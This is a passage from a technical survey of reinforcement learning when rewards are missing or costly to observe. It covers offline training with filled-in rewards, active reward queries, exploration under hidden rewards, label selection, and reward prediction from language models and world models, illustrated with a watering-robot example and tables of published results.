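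The effect disappears when there are both good and bad ways to stay within the data. On the Hopper and Walker2d datasets that combined behaviour from many stages of training, agents trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with true ones. In HalfCheetah, every recorded episode has the same length, so surviving longer does not indicate better performance. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, though expert data still led to expert performance.

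The same difference would apply to the watering robot. If a careful gardener had guided it through the right half of the room, it could do well there just by staying close to the recorded actions. If it had wandered at random, its records would include watered floors and drowned plants, and it would need accurate rewards to tell good actions from bad ones.

Some of the results for UDS seem to come more from good data than from good rewards. Yu and colleagues filtered the data shared between the Meta-World tasks to vary how much of it was successful. When 5% was successful, nearly all the zero rewards were correct, but the average success rate was only 21.4%. When 90% was successful, nearly all the zero rewards were wrong, but the average success rate rose to 57.4%.

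The survival instinct can't explain everything, since UDS scored 4.3 on Hopper with IQL even though most of the data came from experts. But giving every step a reward of zero makes all the data look equally good, while giving zero only to the expert steps makes the rewards favour the random data.

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. They estimate how much a dataset helps by itself with

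J\* / (J\* − lowest score with wrong rewards)

where J\* is the best possible score. If J\* is 100 and the worst of the three wrong rewards still leads to a score of 80, the result is 5. If it leads to a score of 0, the result is 1. A dataset with a high value can't show whether a filled-in reward is accurate, because an agent can do well without accurate rewards.

Neither of the conflicting comparisons includes such a control. Their scores show which combinations of data, rewards and algorithm produced good policies, but they are weak evidence of how well a predictor generalises to unlabelled states. The brain-stimulation simulation may be better evidence, because its data came from random actions instead of expert behaviour.

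### The cost of caution

Cautious estimates make harmful steps less appealing, but they do the same to unfamiliar good ones. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the robot earns 0.3 by watering a familiar plant, and k = 3. The ensemble's average prediction is 0.8 for an unfamiliar orchid and 0.1 for an unfamiliar cactus, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. PDS gives both a reward of 0, so the robot waters the familiar plant instead. If the orchid's true reward is 0.8, the robot loses 0.5 each time it does this.

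Lowering k to 1 would raise the orchid's estimate to 0.5 in this example and leave the cactus's at 0. But it would also give a positive estimate to a harmful object whose average prediction was 0.8. The right value of k depends on how often high but uncertain predictions are correct, and the labelled data may not show this.

More unlabelled data can make excessive caution worse. In a simulated task, Zhu and colleagues found that the regret of UDS grew as they added unlabelled steps, because falsely low rewards made up a growing share of the data.

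## Choosing which rewards to observe

A cautious robot leaves both the orchid and the cactus alone, because it can't tell from its labels which of them needs water. A single label for each might be enough to tell. Researchers call a request for a label a query, and each query usually uses some resource, such as a person's time.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments. Doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient's outcome, and after 200 patients the two treatments look almost equally good. At some point, another evaluation is no longer worth £5,000, even though it would still make the estimates more precise.

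### When a label is worth its cost

A label helps an agent only if it could change what the agent does later. Suppose the watering robot has n rounds left and waters one of two plants each round. The familiar plant always gives a reward of 0.6. The unfamiliar plant either always gives 1 (probability 0.3) or always gives 0 (probability 0.7). Each time the robot observes a reward, c is subtracted from its total reward.

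If the robot never asks, it waters the familiar plant throughout and earns 0.6n. If it waters the unfamiliar plant once and asks for the reward, there are three effects:

- It expects 0.3 in that round instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.3.
- It pays c.
- With probability 0.3 it finds the better plant and earns 0.4 more in each of the n − 1 remaining rounds, an average gain of 0.12 per round.

The expected gain from asking is therefore

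0.12 · (n − 1) − 0.3 − c

With c = 2, the query is worthwhile only if at least 21 rounds remain. With 50 rounds it gains 3.58, and with 10 rounds it loses 1.22.

If the unfamiliar plant's reward could be anything between 0 and 0.5, the robot would be just as uncertain about it, but a label wouldn't help it choose, because the familiar plant would be better either way. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for agents that learn from an expert's behaviour. An agent trying to learn the reward function may ask about states it already knows to avoid, which is unnecessary if it only needs a good policy.

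The calculation also has to account for all the drawbacks of a query. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which studies assistants that ask their users questions, subtracts one penalty for the question and another for the user's answer.

### Why the exact value is hard to compute

Real labels are often noisy, so one may not be enough to change a decision. Suppose the unfamiliar plant gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and its chance of giving 1 is either 0.8 (with probability 0.3) or 0.2 (with probability 0.7). Its expected reward is then 0.38. If the robot asks once and sees a 1, its estimate rises to 0.58, which is still below 0.6. No single label can change the robot's choice, so if it considers only one query at a time, it never asks for a label.

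After two 1s in a row, however, the estimate is 0.72. The first query is valuable because it may lead the robot to make a second. With 1,000 rounds left and 2 subtracted from the total reward for each label, a robot that asks once, and asks again if the first label is 1, gains about 24 more on average than one that never asks.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in multi-armed bandits, where an agent faces the same choice among K actions in each of n rounds. Regret here includes the cost of the queries:

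regret = expected sum over rounds of (μ\* − R + cQ)

μ\* is the average reward of the best action, R is the reward received, and Q is 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it doesn't. The best strategy asks for a number of rounds and then never again. If the agent doesn't ask in one round, it faces the next with the same information and less time to use it.

To find the best stopping point exactly, the agent has to plan for every set of labels it might have seen. If rewards are 0 or 1, two counts per action summarise those labels, so with K actions and n rounds the number of possible situations grows in proportion to n^(2K). This quantity is about 2.6 million for two actions and 40 rounds, and 10⁴⁸ for six actions and 10,000 rounds.

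Penalising each reward observation also makes the learning problem harder. In an ordinary bandit, comparing two nearly equal actions adds little regret, because choosing the wrong one loses little. If each observation carries a penalty c, every observation used in the comparison adds c to the regret, however close the actions are. The worst-case regret over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

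### Rules of thumb for asking

Since the exact value is out of reach, Krueger and colleagues tested approximations. Their rule for bandits estimates m, the number of further labels needed to change the agent's mind about which action is best. The agent asks if

c · m < α · (expected loss from committing to the current favourite)

where α is a setting. With c = 2, m = 5 and α = 1, it asks if committing now would lose more than 10 over the remaining rounds. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and costs of 2 and 50, this rule was never quite the best, but its performance varied less with the cost than that of the alternatives.

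In tasks with many states, some labels are useless because the agent has no choice to make. Every game of chess begins with the same position, so a reward for being in it can't affect which moves are best. To recognise such cases, Krueger and colleagues compare two simulated agents, one of which knows the reward for action a in state s while the other has only the current estimate. The average difference in their returns, V, is the value of that information for one episode. With E episodes left, the agent asks for the reward up to

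N(s, a) = k · E · V / c

times, where k controls its eagerness. With k = 1, 1,000 episodes left and V = 0.02, it asks 20 times at a cost of 1 and twice at a cost of 10.

The test environments included a ten-state corridor with a reward only at the end, and another that forks just before the end. In the forked corridor, this method did best because it didn't observe rewards in the states before the fork. In the plain corridor, it earned more reward than the alternatives but observed rewards too often, so it did worse once the penalties for observing were deducted. A simpler method did better there. It simulates how well the agent would do if it observed the reward for every action N times, and picks the best N. With the higher penalty, never observing rewards also did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

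### Planning over beliefs

Schulze and Evans approximate the exact calculation instead. Their agent has a belief, a probability distribution over possible rewards and transitions, and treats it as part of the state. Only a query can change the agent's belief about the rewards. The best policy for this enlarged problem includes the best choice of when to query.

The agent searches for that policy with Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. BAMCP, an existing algorithm of this kind, almost never queried rewards. Once a simulation went beyond the part of the future it had searched, BAMCP completed it with a policy that ignored the rewards revealed by simulated queries. Queries therefore seemed to carry a penalty and no benefit, and without them the policy used to complete simulations never improved. BAMCP++, the new version, lets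 the simulated agent learn from simulated rewards and averages several simulations before it evaluates a query.

In a bandit whose two actions gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, with a query cost of 0.5, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible return minus the cost of three queries once there were more than 15 rounds. BAMCP did little better than random choice. But even BAMCP++ could undervalue information. With 15 rounds, it still wrongly rated not querying above querying at the start after 100,000 simulations.

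Schulze and Evans also used two kinds of corridor. In "Late Fork", the agent's only choice comes at the end, so only the rewards at the fork matter. In "Early Fork", the choice comes at the start, and every later reward affects which branch is better. The table gives average returns after query costs. With "First N", the agent queries the reward for each action the first N times it takes that action. "Mind-changing" is a version of the rule from Krueger and colleagues.

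| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing | First N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random tasks, which had only five states and three actions, but did much worse than other methods on the longest task, where it had to plan over 250 steps with the same number of simulations. Asking about every action's reward a few times also worked well, partly because all rewards were 0 or 1, so no action needed far more labels than another.

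### Why optimism fails

When rewards are visible, many exploration methods avoid these calculations by starting with optimistic guesses. In the corridor with two coins and a button, this fails because the agent never sees the reward that would correct its guess.

Suppose the agent's optimistic guess is 1 for both coins. The near coin is one move away and is actually worth 0.1. The far coin is eight moves away and is worth 1. With γ = 0.99, collecting the near coin seems to be worth 0.99 and collecting the far coin 0.92. Pushing the button first would only subtract its penalty, so the agent takes the near coin without pushing it. If it could see the reward, its estimate would fall towards 0.1, and it would soon try the far coin.

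A reward predictor doesn't solve this problem, because it gets no labels for the coins unless the agent pushes the button. Thompson sampling also fails. It draws one possible task from the agent's belief and acts as if that task were real, so the agent has no reason to give up reward for information. Q-learning learns to avoid queries too, because asking always earns c less than taking the same action without asking.

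### Visiting what the agent has tried least

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, therefore separate exploration from reward estimates altogether. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including the monitor's state, such as whether the button is on. At every step it does the following:

1. Pick the least-tried combination of state and action as a goal, and let N be its count.
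2. Compute log t / N, where t is the number of steps so far.
3. If the result is above a threshold, move towards the goal. Otherwise, take the action with the highest estimated value.

To navigate, the agent learns a successor function for each goal, which estimates the discounted number of future visits to that goal. It learns each function by Q-learning, with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent always sees this reward, so hidden task rewards can't mislead its exploration.

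Because log t grows slowly, exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. The researchers prove that the agent tries everything infinitely often and that its behaviour approaches the optimal policy, if the agent can reach any state from any other and can observe each reward in at least some circumstances.

They tested the method in eight small environments, both with visible rewards and with each of five kinds of monitor. One monitor hid nonzero rewards at random half the time. To reveal rewards, the others required a request that carried a penalty, a button, the right choice among four experts, or a sequence of correct actions. All the agents filled in hidden rewards from a table of past labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of exploration. In nearly all the environments, only the new method reached the optimal policy in most of its 100 runs, whatever the monitor. Optimism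 worked best in deterministic environments with visible rewards, but it failed even with the random monitor.

The method needs a separate successor function for each state-action pair, so this version suits only small tasks. It also explores everything equally, including places where no label ever appears.

### When some rewards never appear

The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues can stop looking for such labels. It aims to learn the minimax-optimal policy, which treats every reward the agent can never see as the lowest possible one. The agent doesn't know in advance which rewards those are. If it is optimistic about unseen rewards, it may keep trying to observe them forever, but if it is pessimistic from the start, it may never find the ones it could have seen.

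The algorithm estimates the rewards and transitions from its records and alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimise" episodes, it plans with the estimated rewards plus bonuses for uncertainty that shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the relevant count. It assigns the lowest possible value to any environment reward it has never seen. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the task and plans to see rewards it hasn't seen yet.

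For each combination of state and action, the bonus for observing depends on how likely a label still seems. After n attempts without one, the algorithm uses the upper limit

1 − exp(−b/n)

where b sets the confidence level. With b = 3, the limit is 0.95 after one attempt, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

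Kazemipour and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many steps the agent spends following a policy noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal one. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If rewards are seen 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times higher. For a simpler bandit problem, they show that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on ρ.

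In one test, an agent had to reach a treasure without entering cells whose reward of −10 it could never see. The new algorithm learned to avoid these cells, while the least-tried method kept visiting them. The new algorithm did better in 43 of the earlier study's 48 combinations of environment and monitor, and about equally well in the other five. Knowing in advance how the monitor worked reduced the training needed in the treasure task by about 30%.

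The treasure test favours pessimism because the hidden rewards were the lowest possible. According to the paper, the least-tried method would eventually avoid cells with hidden rewards if its initial reward estimates were pessimistic instead of random. Some of the difference on that task therefore comes from the initial estimates, not the exploration strategy.

### Labels that follow the policy

Larger tasks have too many states for an agent to count or for people to label. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, three processes ran at the same time: the policy trained on predicted rewards, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its recent behaviour, and the predictor trained on all the comparisons so far.

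The predictor adds up its rewards over each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the first total is higher by 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the predictor to make the people's actual choices as probable as possible.

On simulated robot tasks, the agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. On Atari games, the agents trained with 5,500 comparisons had more mixed results. People typically took three to five seconds to make each comparison. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from less than an hour of feedback.

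To choose its queries, the system sampled many pairs of clips and sent people those on which an ensemble of predictors disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and suggested choosing queries by their expected value of information instead.

They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated answers based on the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies became extremely long.

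A plausible explanation is that early play contained many lost points and few long rallies, so endless rallies were still unvisited states when people labelled those clips. The policy later visited these states constantly, but nobody labelled them, so nothing corrected the predictor. Asking people to label the policy's current behaviour would have covered the states that had become important. The early labels should still be kept, because the relearning failures in HalfCheetah suggest that a predictor trained mostly on good behaviour may be a poor guide for a new policy starting from scratch.

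### Choosing labels for recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning the policy can't collect new data, but a person can still label some of the recorded steps. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) asked which states to label when the budget covers only some of them. They set the remaining rewards to zero or the lowest possible value instead of training a reward predictor.

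No simple rule for choosing states to label worked best in every task. In a grid with a cliff, labelling 30% of the states gave a return of −93 when they were chosen based on the current policy's visits, and −1,275 when they were chosen uniformly at random. Random choice was better in a task with two rooms joined by a narrow passage. With half the states labelled, it gave a return of 0.7, compared with 0.2 for both a rule based on visits and one that favoured the surroundings of high-value states. Those two rules tended to miss the passage, which was essential but rarely visited.

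Finding the best set of states by testing every possible set is impractical even in small tasks. There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25 states out of 50, and testing 2,000 a minute would take about 120,000 years. Adding the most useful state one at a time takes only 950 tests, and its results came close to the best. But each test measures a policy's true return, which is usually as hard to obtain as the labels. The best sets tended to contain states along good routes, nearby states from which the agent could recover after a mistake, and states with penalties.

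When labels also train a reward predictor, each one informs the estimates for similar steps. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, analyse this case for linear rewards and the pessimistic estimates of PDS. They prove that the regret is at most

A + 2α/(1 − γ) · √(average of w² over the best policy's steps)

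Here w is the confidence width and α is the factor that converts it into an error bound. The term A depends on the recorded transitions, so labels can't reduce it. Labels reduce the second term only if they reduce w on steps that the best policy takes.

Nobody knows those steps in advance, so their method, SURE, gives each unlabelled step the score

ρ · w² / (1 + w²)

where ρ is higher for steps that can lead to states the current policy values highly. The method estimates this with successor features, which extend the successor functions above to larger tasks. For equal ρ, a step with w = 1 scores about 50 times as high as one with w = 0.1. To guard against wrong value estimates, ρ also gives some weight to all the recorded behaviour.

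The table shows the percentage of states that needed labels before the learned policy reached 95% of the return achieved with every reward labelled.

| Task | Random | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 2.25% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 0.20% |
| Large maze | 2.88% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 0.15% |
| HalfCheetah | 7.06% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 0.71% |

In the large maze, choosing by uncertainty alone required 18.6 times as many labels as SURE and was hardly better than random choice. Much of the uncertainty was in places that a good route never passes through. The percentages look small because the datasets are large. For example, 0.15% of the large maze's four million steps is about 6,000 labels.

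Active selection has had less favourable results with comparisons between language model outputs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) found that choosing the most uncertain comparisons worked poorly at first and caught up later. D-optimal design, which spreads queries widely across feature space, did well early and then stalled. The paper's method combines both criteria and did better than either alone. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with selection by uncertainty and predicted reward, and found random selection hard to beat at equal budgets. New selection methods therefore need to be compared with random selection.

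### Confident mistakes

Choosing queries by uncertainty misses the mistakes that a predictor makes with high confidence. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue. The classifier is highly confident in a large region where it is wrong, so it never queries that region. It queries uncertain points that it already classifies correctly, and learns little from them.

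The watering robot could make the same mistake with cacti. If every predictor in its ensemble had learned the rule based on c₂, all of them would predict +1 for watering a cactus. The robot would query the objects on which the predictors disagreed, although one label for a cactus would correct the rule. SURE has the same weakness because a step with a small width gets a low score even if its prediction is wrong.

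In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) choose which labels to request by how much the true answer would change the agent's learning signal. A mistake can therefore rank high even when the agent is confident in it. The agent can't calculate this change before it has the answer, so a second network learns to predict it from earlier labels. That network may also overlook a kind of mistake that no earlier label has revealed.

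Reserving part of the budget for random queries gives some protection that doesn't depend on any predictor. If confident mistakes make up 1% of the recorded steps, 300 random labels have a 95% chance of including at least one. For the plastic fern, which appeared in one labelled step out of 100,000, the chance would be 0.3%. But once a policy has learned to water the fern forever, almost any random label from its recent behaviour would reveal the error. By then the robot has wasted some water, which is a minor loss, but the loss might be greater in other tasks.

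### Labelling danger without visiting it

Some states are too harmful to visit just to find out their rewards. The least-tried method of Parisi and colleagues doesn't avoid them. One of its test grids has 16 cells, some with toxic clouds that give −10 for any action. If the agent spread its 10,000 training steps evenly across the cells, it would take 625 in each toxic cell, for a total reward of −6,250 per cell, while the large coin is worth only 1. The published scores don't include this loss because the researchers measured the final policy's return, not the reward earned during training.

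A person can label a state that is already in the records without anyone repeating the experience. The results of Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that labels for penalty states deserve priority, since the best sets included these states even when the budget was small. The labels don't need to be precise. If a label of −10 is enough to make the policy avoid a fall down the stairs, the policy will be the same even if the true reward is −12.

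An agent could describe a state it hasn't visited and ask a person how bad it would be. Krueger and colleagues left queries about past and hypothetical situations to future work, and noted that they make sense only if the agent's description includes everything that matters. A person shown a picture of the stairs might not know that the robot is carrying a full watering can. The answer also provides only the reward, so to avoid falling, the robot still needs to know which movements would take it over the edge.

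## State representations that carry reward predictions to new settings

A predictor's features determine how far a new state is from the labelled ones, so changing the representation, or how states are described, can bring a new state close to familiar ones. If the representation reduces every camera image to a phrase such as "plant, soil dry", a label for a dry fern by a bright window also applies to a dry fern in a dim corner.

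The same simplification can also remove a difference that affects the reward, such as whether the fern is plastic. If two states share a description but their rewards differ by D, any predictor that uses only the description is wrong by at least D/2 in one of them, however many labels it has. If a living fern is worth +1 and a plastic one −1, the error is at least 1 for one of them. Adding "plastic" to the description removes this minimum error, but the robot still has no labels for plastic plants.

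### Describing states as objects with attributes

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, predict rewards for agents that act through text. Their method, StateFactory, receives a goal, such as "put a hot potato on the dining table", and the agent's actions and observations so far. It uses no reward labels. At each step, it does the following:

1. A language model lists the relevant objects and their attributes, such as potato (temperature: cold, location: countertop).
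2. The language model lists what the goal requires, here potato (temperature: hot, location: dining table).
3. For each required object, the method finds the best match in the current state. A match's score is the similarity of the two objects' names times the average similarity of their attributes.
4. The predicted reward is the average score over all required objects.

A small pretrained network measures how similar two words or phrases are. Suppose the similarity is 0.3 between "cold" and "hot", and 0.4 between "countertop" and "dining table". The cold potato on the countertop then scores 0.35, and heating it raises the score to 0.7. A hot mug on the dining table gets a low score because "mug" is a poor match for "potato".

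### The EPIC distance between reward functions

Two reward functions can give very different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a bonus of the form γ · f(s′) − f(s), as Hlynsson and Wiskott did. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, a measure that ignores both changes.

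The first step replaces each reward function R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. If someone adds the bonus to R, the extra terms cancel and C stays the same. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen distribution of transitions:

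EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfectly opposite rewards.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising another reward function instead of the true one is at most 16K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards. K is a coverage ratio that compares the transitions of the two functions' optimal policies with the chosen distribution. A small distance therefore gives only a weak guarantee for policies whose transitions are rare in this distribution.

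*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises the first step of the EPIC distance for evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that the EPIC distance gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret under the paper's own definition, which covers all pairs of policies instead of only optimal ones.

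Shen and colleagues use a simpler version that skips the first step and correlates the predicted and true rewards over the steps of each recorded episode. The regret bound doesn't carry over to policies that leave those episodes. The measure also ignores scale and offset, so a predictor that always outputs 0.5 plus a tenth of the true reward gets a perfect score. That predictor would fill in missing rewards poorly, because it would assign 0.5 to an unlabelled step whose true reward is zero.

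### Results in five text environments

The benchmark has 2,454 episodes from household tasks (AlfWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), block stacking (BlocksWorld) and text adventures (TextWorld). Half are successful runs in which the true reward rises in equal steps to 1, with a few random actions added at the ends. The other half are random behaviour with a reward of 0. The correlation is undefined for these random episodes because their true reward never changes, so the scores also depend on how the benchmark treats them.

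The table gives EPIC distances, where lower is better. The "judge" is a language model that reads the whole record and estimates progress directly. The row for predictors trained elsewhere gives the average distance for the four predictors, each trained on one of the other environments.

| Method | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
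| Elapsed time only | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| Trained on the same environment | 0.212 | 0.305 | 0.242 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 0.287 |
| Trained elsewhere | 0.573 | 0.574 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.564 | 0.600 |
| Trained on all five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
| Judge | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |

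Predictors trained on labels from one environment did worse in other environments than predictions based on elapsed time alone. Shen and colleagues report that error rose by 138% on average, although the averages in the table imply a rise of about 109%.

StateFactory's average distance was 0.297, which is better (lower) than the judge's 0.322. The judge was the best method that used neither reward labels nor such a representation. The difference is modest, since the two distances correspond to correlations of about 0.82 and 0.79, and the judge did better in two of the five environments. A predictor trained on labels from all five environments did slightly better than both.

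Structuring the description helped. The distance was 0.57 when the goal was compared with the raw text, 0.43 with a text summary, 0.35 with a list of objects, and 0.30 with objects that had separate attributes. The choice of pretrained models mattered about as much. A weaker similarity network raised the distance to 0.45. With Qwen3-30B as the language model, StateFactory's distance was 0.41 even with extended reasoning, higher than the 0.349 for a judge based on the smaller Qwen3-14B.

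The "true" rewards are approximate, because they rise with time during a successful run. In the potato example, the reward rises from 0.33 to 0.50 when the agent walks to the microwave, though the potato is still cold and not on the table. A predictor that tracks only the goal's conditions scores worse because its output doesn't rise at this step.

When an agent used StateFactory to rank its possible actions, its success rate rose from 34% to 56% in AlfWorld, from 85% to 93% in BlocksWorld and from 23% to 35% in ScienceWorld. The baseline agent had no reward predictor, so these gains don't show that StateFactory is a better guide than the judge.

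New environments have new objects and goals, but each goal is stated in words, so StateFactory never has to discover an unstated reason for reward. It instructs the language model to leave anything of uncertain relevance out of the state description. If the agent breaks a vase on the way to the dining table, the vase probably isn't in the description, so the predicted reward wouldn't change.

### Mapping new objects to familiar ones

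The bag-packing robot of Amin and colleagues has no written goal. It has to infer from demonstrations whether modelling clay belongs with the paintbrush. Their method, GIFT, first learns a reward function from the demonstrations, then uses a language model (GPT-4o) to apply it to new objects:

1. The language model compares the demonstrations with runs of an ordinary controller in the same scenes and infers what the person wants, such as "pack art supplies".
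2. It turns this intent into questions that group the objects, such as "is this an art supply?"
3. It maps each new object to a training object with the same role, or to "distractor" if the object is irrelevant.
4. The original reward function scores the scene as if it contained the training objects. Positions stay as they are.

The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping up around a spill, packing a bag and filling a drawer. They used more than 50 objects and kept the training and test objects separate. Each method had to predict which of two runs the person would prefer, over 250 pairs per scene. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking the same language model without giving it the intent. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% in the bag and drawer tasks and by 7% in the other two.

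Some test objects were deliberately misleading, such as the toothbrush from the earlier example and a broomstick that looks like a paintbrush. Matching by appearance or wording produced many errors on these objects, even when the researchers used the test answers to choose the best similarity threshold. In trials with a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured the modelling clay for the bag and a phone for a drawer of valuables.

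In all these tests, the objects were new but the person's intent was the same as in the demonstrations. GIFT can only give a new object a role from training or treat it as irrelevant. For the watering robot, mapping a cactus to an ordinary plant would lead to a predicted reward of +1, and mapping it to "distractor" would remove any reason to water it. If watering harmed nothing in the training data, no mapping could produce the true reward of −1.

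Amin and colleagues also give an error bound:

|reward after mapping − reward before mapping| ≤ L · Σ (1 − K)

K is the similarity between a new state and its match, on a scale from 0 to 1. L limits how fast the learned reward changes with similarity, and the sum is over the steps of a run. Both rewards in the bound come from the learned function, so the bound doesn't limit the error relative to the true reward. Every match in the experiments has K = 1, which makes the bound zero even if the language model chose the wrong object.

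According to the paper, GIFT may infer an intent that is too broad or too narrow, and it doesn't abstain when it is uncertain. The experiments also supplied each object's name, so a robot that had to identify objects from camera images could make further mistakes.

### Rewards from a world model

*RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares camera images instead of words. It uses two world models, networks that predict what a robot's camera will show next. One receives an instruction, such as "place the peach on the plate", and generates a video of the finished task. The first frame it marks as complete becomes the goal image. The other model predicts the result of each action the robot takes and estimates whether the task is done.

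The reward has two parts. The first scores how closely the predicted image resembles the goal image, and the second is 1 if the estimate of completion is above a threshold. Tang and colleagues train the completion estimate to match recorded completion signals, which are effectively success labels, even though they call the reward unsupervised.

The training data came from a simulator with 20 objects, two containers and two tables, which gave 80 scenes. The world models trained on 80% of the scenes, with 1,000 recorded runs per task and scene. Tang and colleagues compared their reward with three others:

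- A rule-based reward, calculated from the simulator's exact state.
- An embedding-based reward, which a small addition to the world model predicts from its internal features.
- A proxy reward, which a separate network predicts from images.

In familiar scenes, policies trained with the rule-based and world-model rewards learned about equally fast, and both did far better than policies trained with the embedding-based and proxy rewards. To test the rewards in a new scene, the researchers plotted each one over a successful run. The rule-based and world-model rewards tracked the robot's progress, the embedding-based reward did worse, and the proxy reward did worst. One successful run can't show whether a reward function would also give high scores to failures.

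The next table gives success rates averaged over four tasks. OpenVLA is a large pretrained robot policy.

| Policy | Training | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Imitation | 47.5% | 9.4% |
| Small network | Simulator, rule-based reward | 83.8% | 26.5% |
| Small network | World model and its reward | 84.7% | 71.2% |
| OpenVLA | Imitation | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| OpenVLA | Simulator, rule-based reward | 93.0% | 57.2% |
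| OpenVLA | World model and its reward | 95.0% | 87.4% |

A better reward is unlikely to explain the average gain of 37.5 percentage points in new scenes, because the rule-based reward also works in new scenes. The policies in the world model were trained on many scenes, whereas those in the simulator were trained on only one, and Tang and colleagues attribute the gain to this variety. Training on the same scenes with each of the four rewards would separate the effect of the reward from that of the variety of scenes.

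Another experiment gives more direct evidence for using a single type of reward. When one policy learned two tasks in the simulator with a different hand-written reward for each, its success rate at moving a pepper to a target fell from 77% to 64%. With the world model's reward for both tasks, the rate rose to 86%.

It is unclear how new the test scenes were. The main text says they included unseen objects, but the supplement describes new combinations of familiar objects and containers. Either way, success meant reaching the same kind of goal, so only the appearance of the scene was new. A goal image also leaves out anything a camera can't capture, such as whether the robot bruised the peach.

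Unlike the other two methods, RoboScape-R predicts transitions as well as rewards, which an agent would need in an unvisited place such as the conservatory. But both predictions would come from the same extrapolation, and the generated video stays stable for only about 300 frames.

### Pretrained knowledge as extra labels

Labels from the left half of the watering robot's room fit several rules about cacti equally well. A language model's training text contains many warnings against overwatering cacti, so its answers could favour the correct rule. Pretraining can therefore partly substitute for extra reward labels, but nobody has checked the model's labels against the task's true reward.

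Suppose the robot's own labels make +1 and −1 equally likely for watering a cactus. If a language model is right about such questions 90% of the time and it answers −1, the probability of −1 rises to 90%. Asking again adds much less, because the model can repeat the same mistake, just as an ensemble's members can share one. For the same reason, GIFT's precaution of taking the most common result of ten runs gives limited protection. The model's accuracy is also unknown until someone compares its answers with true rewards. General knowledge about cacti doesn't reveal what a particular owner wants, such as letting the plants dry out before winter.

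Tests of similar reward predictors for robots show that these errors can be large. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models the same recorded run with differently worded versions of the same goal, using 2,390 runs and 21,673 rewordings. When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the desired result, GPT-5.1 rated 30% of the runs as a failure under one wording and a success under another. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so for 61% of runs, while two smaller models trained on robot reward labels did so for only 9% and 11%.

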